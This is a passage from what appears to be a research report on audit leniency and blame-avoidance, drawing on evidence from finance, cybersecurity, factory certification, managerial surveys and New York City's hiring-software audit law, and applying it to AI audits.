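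However, a board with doubts about a deal has more reason to ask for a fairness opinion, and such a deal would disappoint shareholders with or without one. The same problem affects an earlier comparison of 1,927 deals by Anil Makhija and Rajesh Narayanan. Mergers & Acquisitions' *Regarding Fairness Opinions, Pros Ask What's Fair* reports that sellers in that sample received an average premium of 48% when a bank had given an opinion and 54% when none had. Liu (2015), in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, studied deals from 1996 to 2011, tried to correct for how boards decide whether to seek an opinion, and found that fairness opinions did not reduce shareholders' wealth.

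*Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) sets out two complaints that critics make about the letters. The first is that banks with a conflict of interest approve whatever price the parties have already agreed. The second is that even an honest valuation gives directors little information, because the share price already shows what a listed company is worth. A Purdue University doctoral thesis, *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, supports only part of this. Banks working for buyers did overvalue the companies for sale, on average putting them well above the offer price. But the bias was no greater when the bank's fee depended on the deal going through, although a simple account of conflicts would predict that it would be. Banks working for sellers valued the companies correctly on average,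 and their published opinions gave investors new information.

A fairness opinion can protect a board and still be accurate. The evidence that boards buy these opinions for protection is strongest among acquiring companies, where the opinions are biased and investors react badly to them.

### Investigations that leave no report

A fairness opinion helps a board only if a court sees it. After a cyberattack, however, a company usually wants to keep the investigator's report out of court, because an honest account of what went wrong could help customers sue.

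American law gives companies two ways to keep such an account confidential. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product immunity protects material prepared because of an expected lawsuit. Neither normally covers the work of an investigator the company hires directly to repair its systems. Both may apply if a lawyer hires the investigator, so lawyers now run many of these investigations.

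For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators about how legal privilege affects cybersecurity investigations. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a written final report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

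A change in court rulings helps show what caused this. In 2020 a federal court refused to protect a report on a data breach at the bank Capital One from disclosure, even though lawyers had commissioned it. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of the lawyer's cases produced a written report before the ruling and at most 25% did afterward. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* describes similar later rulings, including one in 2021 against the law firm Clark Hill, which had shared its report widely and used it to run the business.

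Unlike the hospital in the earlier model, a company under attack has to investigate to get the intruder out, so these companies investigated but kept the findings off paper. Investigators warned that staff who hear recommendations only by telephone cannot check a year later whether they have followed them, and that a technical team without a report has a harder time getting money for repairs. Many of the lawyers thought a spoken briefing was enough, but some did not.

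The reports that do get written are also a biased sample, which makes corporate security look better than it is. Several lawyers were less likely to want a report if the company's security had been very poor. One would order a full report only when nobody's personal information had been stolen, because then there was no risk that anyone would see the report.

Lawyers also influenced who investigated. Some law firms handle thousands of breaches a year and recommend investigators for them, so an investigator who annoys one firm can lose many future clients. One investigator described the lawyer coordinating the response as "the most important client". Other investigators were wary of suggesting tests that the lawyers had not requested. DeAngelo described the same pressure in accounting, but here the client the investigator most needs to keep is the law firm.

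Security checks made before any attack resemble AI audits more closely, and courts rarely protect them. Several lawyers said they toned down these assessments, for example by removing dramatic language, and one had asked for a terrible report to stay in draft. They defended this by saying that security firms exaggerate problems to sell repairs. Most interviewees did not think companies were avoiding the checks altogether, because preventing an attack mattered far more to them than the small risk of helping a future opponent in court. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the theory, in which fear of liability stops buyers from checking at all.

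Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or exactly what causes it. They also have no figures on whether companies without written reports suffer more attacks later.

### Replacing the auditor before the verdict

Company accounts provide the longest record of auditor shopping, which accounting researchers call opinion shopping. An auditor who seriously doubts that a company can survive another year must add a warning to the audit report. The warning can frighten lenders and investors, so managers have a reason to replace an auditor who is about to give one.

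Switching auditors can reduce a company's chance of receiving a warning even if companies that switch still receive many, because those companies are often in trouble already. Early research took those warnings as evidence that switching did not work. Suppose a failing company has a 60% chance of a warning from its present auditor and a 45% chance from a new one. Switching helps it, although it is still far more likely to receive a warning than a healthy company that keeps its auditor.

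Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, dealt with this by estimating what reports British companies would have received if those that switched auditors had stayed and those that stayed had switched. Lennox used the companies' records to model how a company's finances, past opinions and decision to switch affected its chance of an unfavourable report. Companies would have received unfavourable reports more often under the opposite decisions, which implies that they were shopping successfully. This approach also counts keeping a lenient auditor as opinion-shopping.

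Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, then applied the approach to American companies that dismissed their auditors between 1996 and 1998, and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals. Those dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than the others, when managers would have had a better idea of what the auditor was going to conclude. *Opinion Shopping and the Role of Audit Committees*, a review of the study, notes that it also found companies often dismissed auditors against the wishes of their audit committees, the directors who are supposed to supervise the audit.

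According to CFO, a publication for finance executives, researchers later estimated that 57% of the companies they studied had shopped for an opinion. Only 16% of those companies received a warning about their survival, compared with 28% of the others. The 57% figure is not comparable to the earlier 17%, which is a share of dismissals rather than companies. Neither estimate is based on direct evidence of motive. The researchers inferred shopping from a statistical model, so some companies counted as seeking leniency may have chosen their auditor for another reason.

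Companies can also shop for a better opinion without changing firms. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* found that when a company obtained a better opinion after changing the partner in charge, the new partner tended to have a record of giving more clean opinions than the old one. In *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality*, American companies improved their opinions by moving to another office of the same firm. However, Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or an Accurate One* describes research concluding that companies making such moves were mostly looking for larger offices with relevant expertise. Each explanation could be true of some companies, and an AI company that asks for a particular team within an evaluation firm could have either motive.

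A new auditor may give a wrong opinion without being lenient. Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found that British managers switched auditors to avoid unfavourable reports, but also that switching reduced accuracy because the new auditor knew less about the company. A rule that forces companies to change auditors regularly, to prevent cosy relationships, would therefore also make opinions less accurate.

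### Garages that fail cars

Many American states require exhaust tests for cars. In New York, owners choose which private garage does the test. An owner whose car fails must pay for repairs that mostly benefit other people, so nearly every owner wants a pass.

Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel analysed 28 million of these tests from more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed similar cars more often, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New garages appeared to use leniency to win their first customers. Thomas Hubbard had found the same kind of pressure in California, where drivers were about 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

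New York limited what garages could charge, so they could not compete freely on price. Competition may do less damage where garages can. The researchers also did not retest the cars the way back-checkers retested Gujarat's factories. They inferred leniency from the fact that a new garage nearby doesn't make a car's exhaust cleaner.

The vehicle owners had little need for protection from blame, since nobody was likely to sue them over their exhaust fumes. They wanted to obey the rule cheaply. Lenient testing therefore requires only customers who don't want bad results and can switch to another tester.

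### Ratings that opened a market

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities, then chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A, its top rating, in 2006 were eventually downgraded. This figure alone does not prove that the agencies were lenient, because honest agencies might also have failed to predict how steeply house prices would fall.

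John Griffin and Dragon Tang found better evidence in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). They examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt divided into layers, the top layer being the last to lose money. A leading rating agency often gave triple-A ratings to a larger top layer than its own main model supported. The securities that benefited most from these adjustments were later downgraded the most. The agency's default standard for triple-A was also looser than the one it published. After correcting for both the adjustments and the looser standard, the average triple-A layer had only enough protection against losses for a BBB rating, three letter grades lower.

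More competition does not seem to have helped. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn reported in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained corporate bond business, the two established agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Later researchers questioned this, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were changing for other reasons.

Nearly a decade before the crisis, the law professor Frank Partnoy argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that rating agencies could prosper without being accurate because regulators had written ratings into their rules. A bank might need less capital to hold a bond with a high rating from an approved agency, and some funds could buy only bonds with such a rating. Partnoy argued that the agencies were therefore selling "regulatory licenses", or permission to enter a market, which borrowers would pay for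 even if investors learned nothing new from the rating.

In 2003 American regulators approved another credit rating agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, whose ratings investors could already read. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found that interest costs then fell for borrowers whom Dominion had rated more highly than the other agencies had, by about 0.39 percentage points for a rating one step higher. Approval did not change the information in the ratings, so most of the fall probably came from regulated investors being allowed to rely on them when buying bonds, although some investors may have taken approval as a sign that Dominion was reliable.

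Partnoy's argument is about complying with rules, but the same ratings could also protect fund managers from blame. A manager who lost money on triple-A securities had bought what the rules allowed and what other managers were buying. If a law treats an AI audit certificate as permission to sell a product, companies will pay for the certificate regardless of what the audit can detect. How informative the audits are will then depend on how strictly somebody checks the auditors.

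### A factory certified three weeks before it burned

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. Barred windows and locked exits trapped many of them. About three weeks before the fire, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. RINA had relied on a local subcontractor for the inspection.

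In 2020 a Pakistani court sentenced two men to death for starting the fire as part of an extortion attempt. Fire exits have to work whatever starts the fire, even arson that an auditor could hardly have foreseen. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs disasters from physical evidence, simulated the fire for a legal organisation that supported the victims' families. It concluded that better exits, alarms and other ordinary precautions would have saved many lives. The group was working for one side, but survivors' accounts agree with its conclusion about the exits.

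The certificate could have been wrong because the inspector was careless or lenient. Managers may also have unlocked the doors for the day of the visit, so even a diligent inspector who came by appointment would have seen open exits. But they could not have hidden the factory's wooden mezzanine floor for the visit. The distinction between faults that can and can't be hidden matters for AI because a company can prepare a model or its staff for an announced evaluation. An evaluator who looks only at what the company presents will miss any faults it has hidden.

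It is less clear whether the certificate protected anyone from blame. The factory's main customer, the German discount retailer KiK, agreed in 2016 to pay another $5.15 million in compensation. Four Pakistanis (one survivor and three relatives of the dead) sued KiK in Germany, but in 2019 the court dismissed their case because they had sued too late, so it never had to decide whether a buyer may rely on a factory's certificate. Ali Enterprises is therefore strong evidence that a factory can get a respected certificate despite a fatal and visible fault, but it gives little support to the idea that such a certificate offers protection in court.

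One fire also cannot show how often factory audits fail this way. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill looked for patterns in nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory had paid for the audit and when the same auditor had visited before. They also reported fewer when the audit team had less training or experience, so lack of skill was part of the problem.

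### The allegations against Delve

A 2026 dispute concerned certificates that many AI start-ups buy. A company that sells software to large businesses usually needs a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant describes tests of the company's data security and gives an opinion on the results. Delve, which two MIT dropouts founded in 2023, sells software that it promises will make getting the report much faster.

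In March 2026 an anonymous former client, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company supplied clients with invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself for willing audit firms to sign. The main evidence is a set of leaked draft reports. DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of 494 SOC 2 drafts. The 259 drafts of the more demanding kind of report, which covers how well security measures worked over a period, all contained identical tests and conclusions, including the ungrammatical statement that a measure was untestable "because there no security incidents". Some drafts included the auditor's verdict before the client had described its own systems.

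Delve denies the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* argues that independent, licensed auditors test the security measures and issue the final reports, that clients may choose their own auditor, and that shared wording is normal because companies follow the same standards. It describes the board minutes as templates for clients to edit. The chief executive, Kaushik, later wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and offering clients free new audits. He also alleged that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, stolen data and used it in a smear campaign. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reports that the start-up investor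 Y Combinator has dropped Delve from its directory. One of the founders described this as "parting ways".

The leaked documents are drafts, so they cannot prove what the auditors did before signing. Standard wording would explain the repeated descriptions of security software, but it explains less well why a report had finished conclusions about a company that had not yet described its systems. In these accounts, no court or regulator had ruled on the accusation of fraud, and it remains unproven.

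DeepDelver's account of being a Delve customer bears more directly on why companies buy such reports. The firm wanted to close sales and to "get it over with". Delve first quoted $15,000, then dropped to $6,000 when the firm mentioned a competitor. Staff adopted security policies they knew were inaccurate because they had no time to rewrite them. Some of the firm's own customers accepted the report without reading it. Others asked for the results of a simulated attack that had never happened, and the firm lost several deals while it tried to catch up. Relying on a weak report thus lost the firm money when customers asked for the underlying evidence, much as it could for a hospital before a well-informed court.

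The accounting profession has responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that the reviewers who check audit firms' work often cannot detect copying from a single report. If a firm looks risky, reviewers may now select about five of its SOC 2 audits and compare them for identical tests, sample sizes and risk assessments. This should catch auditors who copy, but it would miss an auditor who does just as little testing and writes each client an original report.

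### When reputation and liability kept standards up

Not every auditor who depends on clients' fees becomes lenient. Ramgopal Venkataraman, Joseph Weber and Michael Willenborg studied American companies selling shares to the public for the first time, when an auditor faces a much greater risk of having to pay investors. The companies reported their audited profits more cautiously in the accounts for the share sale than in later accounts, and the auditors charged more for the riskier work. The threat of having to pay apparently made audits stricter, as the insurance explanation predicts if the auditor's own money is at stake.

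An auditor's reputation can matter even where lawsuits are rare. In Germany, investors had little prospect of recovering money from auditors. KPMG's German firm had approved the accounts of ComROAD, a technology company that had invented most of its sales. Weber, Willenborg and Jieying Zhang reported in 2008 that shares in KPMG's other German clients fell by about 3% on news of the scandal, and that more clients than usual left the firm that year. Douglas Skinner and Suraj Srinivasan found a similar reaction in Japan after a large fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo, which ChuoAoyama audited. ChuoAoyama's clients were paying for a name that investors trusted, and when it lost that trust they began to leave, before it was clear that the firm would close.

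The rating agencies behaved better in some markets than in others. In a 2003 paper, Federal Reserve economists Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison examined corporate bond downgrades and found no sign that the agencies delayed them to please the borrowers who paid them most. They concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. Thousands of companies issue corporate bonds, so an agency risked little by offending one of them. But a few banks arranged a large share of the mortgage securities, and each could take a great deal of business to another agency. Evaluators of the most advanced AI models are in a position closer to that of the agencies rating mortgage securities.

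In the German and Japanese cases, the auditor's reputation suffered only after the fraud became public and investors could see who had approved the accounts. An AI evaluator that misses a fault may keep its reputation, either because the fault causes no visible accident or because nobody can trace the accident back to the evaluation.

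## What buyers, managers and auditors say

Evidence from other industries mostly shows what buyers did, so researchers have to infer why. Some researchers have instead asked managers about their own defensive decisions, and AI auditors about the clients who hire them.

### How often managers admit to protecting themselves

*C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018), short for "cover your ass", reports a survey of 950 managers in a large German public administration. The researchers defined defensive decisions, told the managers that these are frequent in organisations, and then asked how many of their 10 most important decisions in the past year "had a defensive component". The average answer was 2.5. About 80% admitted to at least one, and 17% to five or more. The answers did not differ significantly between the top and bottom of the hierarchy.

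The wording makes the average hard to interpret. A manager who picked the best supplier but kept a careful file in case anyone complained might count that decision as defensive, although it was not under the researchers' definition. Telling people that such decisions are frequent may also have made them more willing to admit to defensive decisions, or more likely to search for one to report.

Nobody knows exactly how many managers received the survey, because each level of the hierarchy had to forward the invitation to the next. The researchers guess between 1,500 and 2,700, out of about 20,000. They consider 2.5 a conservative figure, since bosses who expected embarrassing answers may not have forwarded the invitation, and people tend to under-report such behaviour even anonymously. But managers who were fed up with defensive decisions may have been especially keen to reply, which would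 raise the figure.

Marx-Fleck and colleagues put the usual share of defensive decisions at two to five in ten, although the studies they cite come from the same circle of researchers. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Play it safe!* (2019), a press release about the German survey, mentions preliminary findings that defensive decisions are even more common in private companies. It also discloses that two of the survey's three authors co-founded a spin-off company, Simply Rational, so they may benefit if organisations take the problem seriously.

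### Quarrels matter more than courts

The survey also asked for examples, and 298 managers gave a relevant one. In 35% of these, the manager wanted to avoid a conflict with colleagues or subordinates. In another 19%, the manager gave in to pressure from above. One respondent expected severe consequences from keeping a senior manager in the team, but did so to avoid a confrontation. Parts of the team's services then stalled for 16 months. Another gave a job to an internal candidate because superiors wanted it, although an outsider was better qualified. Most managers, unlike most doctors, did not consider legal consequences an important reason to decide defensively.

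These examples suggest that blame avoidance explains only some of the 2.5 decisions. The respondent who kept the senior manager did so to avoid an unpleasant conversation, and probably made later blame more likely.

Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their team treated failure as something to learn from. Artinger and colleagues measured the team's attitude with eight statements, for example that the first thing the team does after an error is search for the person responsible. The correlation was moderate (-0.31), and all the measured factors together, including age, experience and job satisfaction, explained only about 13% of the variation in defensive decisions between managers. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a manager who often decides defensively has a reason to describe the team as unforgiving.

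To test causation, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues later gave 315 managers in one large organisation invented scenarios in which the best option for the organisation was not the safest one for themselves (*Coping with uncertainty*, 2025). According to a summary of the experiment, *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (Tran, Nandula and colleagues, 2025), about 18% made the most defensive choices when people could not speak up safely and the boss was not honest and consistent. The figure was 12% when people still could not speak up safely but the boss was honest and consistent. When people felt safe, the boss's honesty made no difference. The same rule on AI audits could therefore lead to different purchases in different offices, because some managers have much more to fear from a mistake than others.

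### Putting a price on defensive decisions

The experiment also produced an estimate that defensive decisions cost the organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue. Tran et al. report that the managers said 20% of their own most important decisions were defensive, guessed that the figure for their colleagues was 34%, and valued a defensive choice at about 70% of the best available option.

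Simple multiplication shows roughly how such answers become a percentage. If 20% of decisions each lose 30% of their value, the organisation loses 6%; if 34% do, it loses 10.2%. The published figure is closer to 10.2%, so it seems to depend heavily on what managers believe about one another.

The estimate also relies on each manager's guess about how well a rejected option would have turned out, and it assumes that the value of important decisions rises and falls with revenue. Estimates based on opinion can be much too high. Drawing on doctors' opinions, Jackson Healthcare estimated in 2009 that defensive decisions account for 30% of American health spending, a figure Artinger and colleagues repeat. A more careful calculation by Mello and colleagues came to about 2%. Artinger and colleagues call the 10.8% a first estimate, and it is safer to treat it as a sign that managers think the losses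 are large.

### Officials who insure themselves

Italian officials have more to fear from the law than the German managers did. They can be personally liable for losses they cause to public funds, and the Court of Auditors, which examines public spending, decides such cases. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis used data on liability insurance sold to officials as evidence that fear of personal loss affects public administration. To measure the effects of that fear, they also compared the timing of tenders for public works with how actively the Court intervened.

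Insurance data have an advantage over a survey because officials have to pay for a policy. But buying one shows only that an official is worried, not that the official makes worse decisions, and a fully insured official has less reason to make them. The comparison with tenders is closer to what matters for the public, though the court may also intervene most in offices that were already slow or badly run.

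An officer buying an AI system for the German administration would probably worry more about a quarrel with a superior than about a judge. An Italian officer might worry about both. A certificate could help either officer, even if they don't know how many faults the auditor can find. The German officer needs one from an auditor whose name the superior recognises, and the Italian officer needs a file that the Court of Auditors will accept.

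People who decide defensively already know, or think they know, which option is better. A lack of information explained only 3% of the German examples, although 49% of the managers who suggested a remedy wanted more information or resources. A better audit would do little to help an officer who expects a system to fail but buys it because a superior likes the vendor.

A failed audit might also make it much easier for this officer to refuse a superior's favourite vendor. This protection allows the officer to make the better choice, but only if the auditor is willing to fail the vendor. Likewise, a regulator may find it easier to tell a powerful company that its product is unsafe if an outside auditor has already said so. If the auditor passes nearly everything, the regulator can instead rely on the audit to approve the product and avoid a conflict with the company.

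### What AI auditors said about their clients

Most published accounts of why companies buy AI audits come from auditors rather than buyers. The two main studies rely on evidence gathered by 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft and New York City's law on hiring software had not taken effect, so they describe an early market.

For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) approached 100 people who check AI systems for ethical problems such as bias, and interviewed 34 of them, from 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and the other five employed auditors to check their own systems.

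Most of the auditors said regulation motivated their clients, and reputation was the second most common answer. They mentioned the AI Act far more often than any other law, years before anyone had to comply with it. One American auditor said clients typically came after "significant public backlash or outrage". Others described mixed or changing motives. An auditor in Singapore said companies that start out afraid of the press or regulators soon realise they don't want to use bad models anyway. Some auditors thought an audit depended on one or two senior leaders who believed in it.

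Regulation also influenced what clients asked the auditors to test. The audits focused on bias, privacy and whether anyone could explain a model's output, and they rarely involved the people a system might harm. A buyer who wants protection from blame would probably choose this narrow scope, but so would a buyer who only wants to obey the law as cheaply as possible. The auditors' methods also favoured these topics, because bias is easier to measure than most social harms.

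Almost every audit ended in a technical report for the client's own use. Clients decided whether outsiders would see it, and a few auditors suspected that clients might change a report before showing it to a regulator. A private report does little to persuade customers, though the company can still announce that it had an audit. Engineers can use the report to repair the system, or the company can keep it in case somebody sues, so confidentiality is equally consistent with wanting to learn and wanting protection.

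Many of the auditors had no measure of whether an audit had succeeded, and some had never considered the question. Others judged success by whether the client made changes. One described the satisfaction of removing 20 variables from a client's model and making its results much less unequal between groups.

### What happened to the findings

Clients often did not act on their auditors' advice. Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, identified 438 people at 189 organisations who worked on AI audits or related matters. They received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit, and interviewed leading figures in the field. Among the auditors, 80% had recommended changes that the audited organisation did not make. Of the 43 who answered a question about what they lacked, 28 said they had no commitment from the organisation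 to fix problems within a set time.

Like the share of doctors who practise defensive medicine, the 80% is a share of people rather than decisions, so it includes anyone who had even one suggestion refused. Clients may also refuse for good reasons, such as when a change would make the system less accurate. The survey did not ask whether clients ignored serious findings more often when outsiders were unlikely to hear of them, which a researcher would need to know to learn about motives.

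In the survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure. Many respondents were researchers or advocates, who tend to deal with companies as critics. But some people who had worked inside technology companies said much the same. One internal audit lead thought press coverage was the surest way to get a problem fixed.

Outsiders could rarely check what auditors had found. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their methods, only seven provided any documentation and only four linked to results. Several said confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing more, although 82% supported publishing at least some information about audits. Critics accused the hiring-software company HireVue of misrepresenting the results of an audit it had commissioned from O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, and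 of making people sign a confidentiality agreement to read the report.

### Companies that would rather not know

Fear of blame can also stop a company from commissioning an audit. The auditors in the survey ranked the reluctance of potential clients and the cost of the work as their two biggest obstacles, and several interviewees attributed the reluctance to fear of legal liability. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing company Parity, said that legal teams felt safer not knowing how much their models discriminated. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute said that lawyers blocked internal audits as a way of "maintaining plausible deniability around harm". The internal audit lead at a social media company described the companies' reasoning as "we're going to find a problem, then we're gonna have to fix it".

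This differs from cybersecurity, where most of Schwarcz and colleagues' interviewees did not think that companies were avoiding checks. The difference is probably because a cyberattack hurts the company itself, while a biased hiring tool mainly hurts applicants, who may never discover why they were rejected. The company using the tool has little to gain from finding the fault, like a hospital in the worked example that bears little of the harm.

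Interviews about clients leave out companies that never bought an audit. If the most fearful companies avoid audits, the clients will seem more willing to learn than companies in general. A law requiring every company to have an audit would bring in the reluctant ones, so the average buyer's motives could get worse even as the number of audits rose.

### What the sellers and supporters of audits promise

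In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) take a harsher view than most of the auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed. They reviewed 341 academic studies, along with websites and reports from consultancies, law firms, journalists and other groups. They concluded that consultancies' audits mainly serve the client, for example by protecting it from a reputational crisis. They also say that auditors working under contract typically try to minimise corporate liability.

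That description is part of the review's definition of an internal auditor, so it is a premise rather than a result. The conclusion about consultancies has more evidence, but a consultancy's website is an advertisement, so it shows what the firm expects customers to pay for. Those customers may have other, undisclosed reasons. *Auditing of AI* (2024), another review, attributes voluntary audits to companies' need to "identify and manage reputational and technology-related risks". This could describe a company that wants to find faults, to protect itself from blame, or both.

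Supporters of stricter audits also present protection as a benefit. In the footnote mentioned earlier, Brundage and colleagues write that favourable evidence from an audit "could help exculpate a company". This does not prove that buyers want audits for that reason. The paper's contributors do not come from the leading AI companies that would buy the audits and, according to the paper, need not endorse every claim in it. Buyers may also gain protection without seeking it. For example, a hospital that tests a stroke model to find its errors gets a useful legal record at no extra cost.

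### Why it is hard to ask about motives

The 315 managers rated their colleagues as far more defensive than themselves, which shows one difficulty with this kind of evidence. If the managers were typical of the organisation, the two averages should have matched, so at least one is wrong. People may hide their own defensive decisions, even from themselves. They may also be too suspicious of others, because a cautious choice can look selfish to someone who does not know the reasons for it. In the earlier German survey, managers who named fear as a cause of defensive decisions were mostly talking about colleagues, and none of their examples involved anyone who was especially afraid.

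AI auditors see what a client asks for and what it rejects, but they do not usually attend the meeting where the client decides to hire them. Clients who want a lenient report and auditors who provide one are unlikely to admit it to an interviewer. Auditors also get more work when governments require audits, which is a reason to be cautious when they say only regulation will persuade companies to buy them.

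Some studies of auditors barely address why clients want audits. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI or build audit tools, and they warn that audits under a company's control may give false assurance. But their questions were about tools and obstacles.

Even a frank buyer could give an ambiguous answer. A buyer who says "regulation" may want to comply with an audit requirement to avoid a fine, to have a defence against blame if the system hurts somebody, or to learn whether the system is illegally biased before it denies an applicant a job. None of these interviews and surveys distinguishes between these motives.

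A survey could do so by asking hospital executives, or procurement officers who require certificates from vendors, to choose between two invented auditors when compliance doesn't affect the choice.

| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted faults it finds | 90% | 60% |
| Satisfies the legal requirement | Yes | Yes |
| Well known to courts and other buyers | No | Yes |
| Fee | $50,000 | $50,000 |

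A buyer who only wants to obey the law should have no preference, and one who wants to find faults should choose A. A buyer who chooses B may be thinking of how the choice would look after an accident. To test this, the researchers could tell half of the participants that nobody outside the organisation will ever learn which auditor they chose. If B is much less popular in that half, fear of outside blame probably explains the difference. Testing for fear of blame from a boss would need a separate version of the experiment, and the German examples suggest this fear could matter more than fear of outside blame.

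Another method lets buyers report a motive without revealing which of them had it. Researchers give half of a group of buyers a list of three ordinary reasons for commissioning an audit and ask only how many apply. The other half see the same list plus a fourth reason, "to have something to show if people blamed us". If the first half average 1.8 reasons and the second half 2.2, about 40% of buyers had the fourth reason. The method needs a large sample, because small differences in how people count the ordinary reasons can obscure the result.

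Buyers face no consequences when they choose between hypothetical auditors in a survey, and some would hire a different one in practice. The most convincing study would therefore compare each buyer's answers with the contracts that buyer signed.

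## AI audits required or rewarded by law

Buyers may not admit why they commission an audit, but researchers can watch how they respond when a law changes what they gain from one. New York City makes employers audit some of their hiring software and gives them almost no legal protection in return. Other laws and bills would protect companies that pass an audit or follow a recognised standard.

### What New York City requires

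New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain software to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

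The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer needs an audit if it gives a program's score for each applicant 40% of the weight and gives an interview and a writing test 30% each. Another employer using the same program doesn't need one if it weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule the rest. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software.

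The employer also chooses the auditor, or relies on an audit that the software's vendor has arranged. Whoever commissions the audit normally pays for it. The auditor must not have worked on the software, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The audit fee does not count as a financial interest. Auditors do not need a licence, and the city does not keep a list of approved auditors.

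The required calculation is simple. If the software selects candidates, the auditor divides the share of each group that it selected by the highest share for any group. The result is called the impact ratio. In the city's example, the software selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.98. If the software gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

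Under a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so its law allows an employer with a low ratio to keep using the software, although other laws still forbid discrimination. The calculation also leaves out age and disability. It doesn't measure whether the software picks good employees, so a program that chose people at random would score very well.

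### Employers who published nothing

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit. The sample was largely employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figure may differ for other kinds of work.

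Some of the other 95% may not use such software, and others may use it in a way the law does not cover, so they did not necessarily break the law. Outsiders cannot tell which employers did, an uncertainty Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers who answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using the software for jobs in New York but still used it elsewhere, much like a surgeon who gives up risky operations for fear of being sued.

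The narrow definition resulted partly from lobbying. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, most of whom offered audits or related services under the law. Those who knew how the rules were written said that AI vendors and large employers had pressed the city to weaken the definition. In public comments, civil society groups warned that the wording would let employers declare themselves exempt.

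The silent employers may also have been avoiding blame, because an audit under Local Law 144 gives little protection against lawsuits and can supply evidence for them. The law leaves job applicants free to sue, and it makes the employer publish the same ratios that a lawyer would use in a discrimination case. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 has to weigh a possible city fine for not publishing against a possible lawsuit if it does. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and thought that a federal or private case could cost far more. They knew of no complaints to the city at that point, so even a small fine was unlikely.

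The best evidence that some employers kept quiet to protect themselves comes from auditors. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Neither ignorance of the law nor the price of an audit can explain this, because these clients had already paid for one. Another employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two categories and did not reply when Wright and colleagues asked about it.

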